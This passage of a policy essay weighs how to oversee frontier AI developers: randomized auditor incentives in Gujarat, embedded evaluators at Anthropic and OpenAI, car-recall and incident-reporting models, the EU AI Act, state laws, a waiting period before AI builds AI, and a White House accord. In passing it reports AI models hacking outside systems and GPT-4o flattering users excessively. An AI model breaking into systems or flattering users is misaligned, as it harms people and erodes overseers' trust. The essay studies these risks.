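In 2009 and 2010, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change these rules at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They randomly assigned auditors to those factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

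At the factories with the old rules, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. In response, these factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

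Some auditors worked at both groups of factories and were more honest at those with the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from better auditors. We can't tell from the experiment which change had the largest effect, because most of them began together. The experiment also concerned a quantity that an engineer can measure again the next day, whereas two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether an AI model is deceptive.

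### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators stationing examiners inside large banks.

| | Anthropic (October 2026) | OpenAI (November 2026) |
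|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Can the company veto a report? | No | No, they publish independently |
| What can it change? | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's terms for METR seem stronger, since an evaluator with a fixed scope may miss the most important problem. But Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI admits more organizations, which makes it harder for one friendly evaluator to shape the overall assessment. OpenAI's right to request publication delays could matter a lot when models are replaced within months, because a report published after the next release is too late to influence anyone's decision to use the model it evaluated.

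METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free computing credits. That avoids the most obvious problem in Gujarat, where the inspected companies paid their auditors. But a company can withdraw access from an evaluator it finds too harsh, so the need for access can influence an evaluator much as a fee would. Bank examiners have legal powers, so a bank can't send them away, but even they can become too deferential, as a 2009 review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found.

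A government could easily copy two features of the Gujarat experiment by assigning evaluators to developers and having a second evaluator repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. A regulator could also read the passages that companies redact, so that companies could protect trade secrets without hiding their most embarrassing failures from the regulator.

Inspection mainly counters the pressure from investors' expectations by making cuts to testing visible. If an evaluator publishes what a company tested, investors, insurers and customers can respond. Inspectors may also find warnings that managers ignored. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Inspectors with employee-like access might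 have found those warnings.

Inspection alone leaves few chips idle, since it doesn't delay a release unless the evaluator has to approve it. It does take staff time and risks leaking secrets. A law that required audits would also have to specify what auditors check and who is qualified to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes a proposed federal framework for basing its audits and risk evaluations on prerequisites that it doesn't spell out. Congress can work from at least one draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026), which includes independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

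### The car regulator's early-warning system

Reporting duties are aimed at firms that delay disclosing bad news. Congress strengthened these duties for carmakers in 2000, after failures of Firestone tires, many on Ford Explorers, led to more than 200 deaths. Ford had already replaced such tires in other countries. Carmakers must now send NHTSA regular counts of complaints, warranty claims and reports from dealers, along with claims that a defect killed or injured someone. They must also report recalls abroad.

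Reports like these brought NHTSA close to finding GM's faulty ignition switch more than six years before the recall. In September 2007, an NHTSA official noticed that airbags in some Chevrolet Cobalts and Saturn Ions were not opening in crashes. The official proposed an investigation based on 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports. Two months later, a review panel decided that these cars did not stand out from similar models, and NHTSA did not investigate.

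NHTSA also had a police report that linked one fatal crash to the ignition switch, but its staff overlooked it. In 2015 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that NHTSA did not check whether carmakers' reports were complete, and that carmakers had a lot of freedom in how they categorized an incident. A single employee did the first screening of hundreds of drivers' complaints a day.

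Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over about 11 years. In 2015 it paid a $70 million penalty for this and for not reporting warranty claims. An early-warning system therefore needs someone to audit the reports and enough people to read them.

A reporting rule also needs a deadline that companies can't easily postpone. A carmaker must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a car has a safety defect, so it can delay the deadline by investigating for longer. In 2014, GM paid a $35 million penalty for reporting a defect late, which was the maximum at the time and about two hours of its revenue. A deadline that starts with the first serious incident would be harder to avoid, but it would produce more false alarms.

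Reporting also costs companies money and takes up their attention, and those that search hardest for problems will have the most to report. If investors or journalists treat a high count as proof of a bad product, honest companies suffer. A regulator can reduce this problem by publishing how much each company tests alongside how many incidents it reports.

### What recalling an AI model could mean

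NHTSA can order a recall if a carmaker refuses to start one. This power makes cheap later repair less attractive as a substitute for testing, because the firm no longer decides alone whether a flaw is worth fixing. For a hosted AI model, an order could require the developer to do several things:

- Stop serving the model, or switch off a dangerous function, and return customers to an earlier version.
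- Stop its own staff and agents from using the model.
- Secure or delete the weights, so that nobody can steal them.
- Show that a repaired version passes the full set of safety tests before bringing it back.

OpenAI has taken the first of these steps voluntarily. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users excessively. The withdrawal cost OpenAI little because the previous version still worked and was ready to run. A developer that had deleted its old models, or whose older models had the same flaw, would have to leave chips idle or sell a service it knew was unsafe.

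A recall of an AI model would be wider than a car recall because the regulator would also have to ask which later models might have inherited the flaw. Developers train new models partly on the output of old ones, and use old ones to write code and run experiments. If the model's weights were public, the regulator could order the developer to stop distributing them, but existing copies would remain.

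### Europe's powers and American state laws

The European Union already has a recall power of this kind. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of global annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

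The maximum fine would be about $2 billion for a company that took in $68 billion a year, Anthropic's third-quarter pace. Roughly 12 weeks of delay would cost the same amount at $176 million a week, the highest estimate for the developer that keeps its chips busy. A fine that large could outweigh the gain from rushing one release if the company thought the Commission would probably find out.

The act applies less clearly to work inside a developer's laboratory, because it exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market. Companies can also keep products out of Europe, as Meta did with one of its models in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. Europeans then lose the product's benefits and may still be harmed by its use elsewhere.

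California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. Its full requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger), and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

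California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, a twentieth of what a week's delay cost our developer in one of the cheaper cases, so the law depends more on publicity than on fines. It also holds companies to their own published promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. A law that set minimum standards would not create this incentive. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, though it gave other reasons. The law's revenue threshold keeps the burden off small companies, but its computing-power threshold could miss a model that reached dangerous abilities with more efficient training.

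### A waiting period before AI builds AI

None of these laws limits how fast a company develops its next model. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law that would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause but argues that developers need to go slowly enough to be safe. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also require a waiting period before a significantly more capable model could be used to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put that period at 60 to 90 days.

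Suppose a developer would need 120 days to build its next model with the help of its current one, and a new model would make the work s times as fast. If it has to wait W days before using the new model, it can still do W days of work at the old speed. The wait therefore delays the next model by

W × (1 − 1/s)

| How much the new model speeds up research | Delay from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
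|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 50% faster | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule slows developers little if AI contributes little to research, and most if AI begins to improve itself quickly, which is useful when experts disagree about how fast this will happen. The rule also makes internal tests cheaper. The developer with $50 billion of chips lost about $20 million for each week that testing kept a 10% improvement from its researchers. A compulsory wait keeps the improvement from them anyway, so testing the model during that time costs almost nothing extra.

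A 60- to 90-day wait would cost this developer about $170 million to $260 million in research productivity. Few of its chips would need to sit idle, because they could run the older model, serve customers or do safety research. Medical and scientific advances would reach the public later. The rule would also need a good definition of "significantly more capable", because otherwise a developer could avoid the wait by dividing one big improvement into several small ones.

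According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei's fifth principle would block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar on the same day. A developer gains nothing by finishing its safety work early under a fixed wait, but under a threshold it could train or release its next model first, so the race would speed up safety work as well. But someone has to decide when the safeguards are good enough, and that person would face the same pressure as a drug reviewer near a deadline.

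### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work. Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

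Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, Parekh reports. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since other news may have moved the price, but it suggests that investors won't always punish a delay, particularly if they think the rest of the industry may have to slow down too.

A common rule would reduce the risk much more than one lab slowing down alone. In Gan's race model, if one of three labs cuts its capability research from 50% to 10% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. If all three do so, it falls to 52%. Foreign competitors limit how much a common rule can slow development. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the labs in the model can add no more than 12 months to the takeoff period, even the best common rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

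### The "regulatory capture" objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulated companies shape the rules in their own favor. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which large developers can absorb and makers of small custom models can't. If compliance cost $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of revenue for a company with $68 billion in annual revenue and 10% for one with $1 billion.

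The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most of the small models Sacks has in mind should be exempt. The objection is stronger for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, which would face all of these costs as it reached the frontier. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A leader has an obvious interest in rules that keep every company in its current position.

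Whether the waiting period would do that depends on its wording. If it applied to any model much stronger than the same developer's previous one, everyone would slow down and the leader would stay ahead. If it applied only to models stronger than any already available, it would slow the leader and let others catch up. A leader that wanted protection from competitors would prefer the first version. Auditing costs would favor large companies under either version.

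Sacks would rather rely on product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability leaves more room for small companies, but even a firm that pays for all the harm it causes gains by releasing before its rivals. Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), although the leaders of several other AI companies also called for limits that week.

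### The White House accord

American developers have already agreed to some common safety measures. On September 29, 2026, the president and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
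2. An internal team that checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the results.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and it doesn't require companies to publish the audits. In Gan's model, it does not slow the race. If the companies choose and pay the auditors, the results from Gujarat give reason to expect flattering reports. The board committee could still help, since directors who hear about problems directly can't rely on a manager's summary.

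The accord's measures are so limited that they cost little. They delay no products and leave no chips idle. The accord may slightly favor large companies if customers come to expect all four layers from smaller ones. Its text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law, and Amodei called it only "a start". No new law had followed by early December.

Competition law could limit further cooperation between companies. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that even this may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to slow research would raise more concerns, because competitors who jointly delay better products can harm customers much as a cartel does. A law requiring the slowdown would avoid this problem and also bind companies that refused to sign.

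A shared speed limit would also make cheating more rewarding. If every other developer waits 90 days, one that secretly uses its new model gains a lead it couldn't have had in an open race. Someone would have to check which models each company's researchers were using. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could do that if a law gave them access and required them to report what they found.
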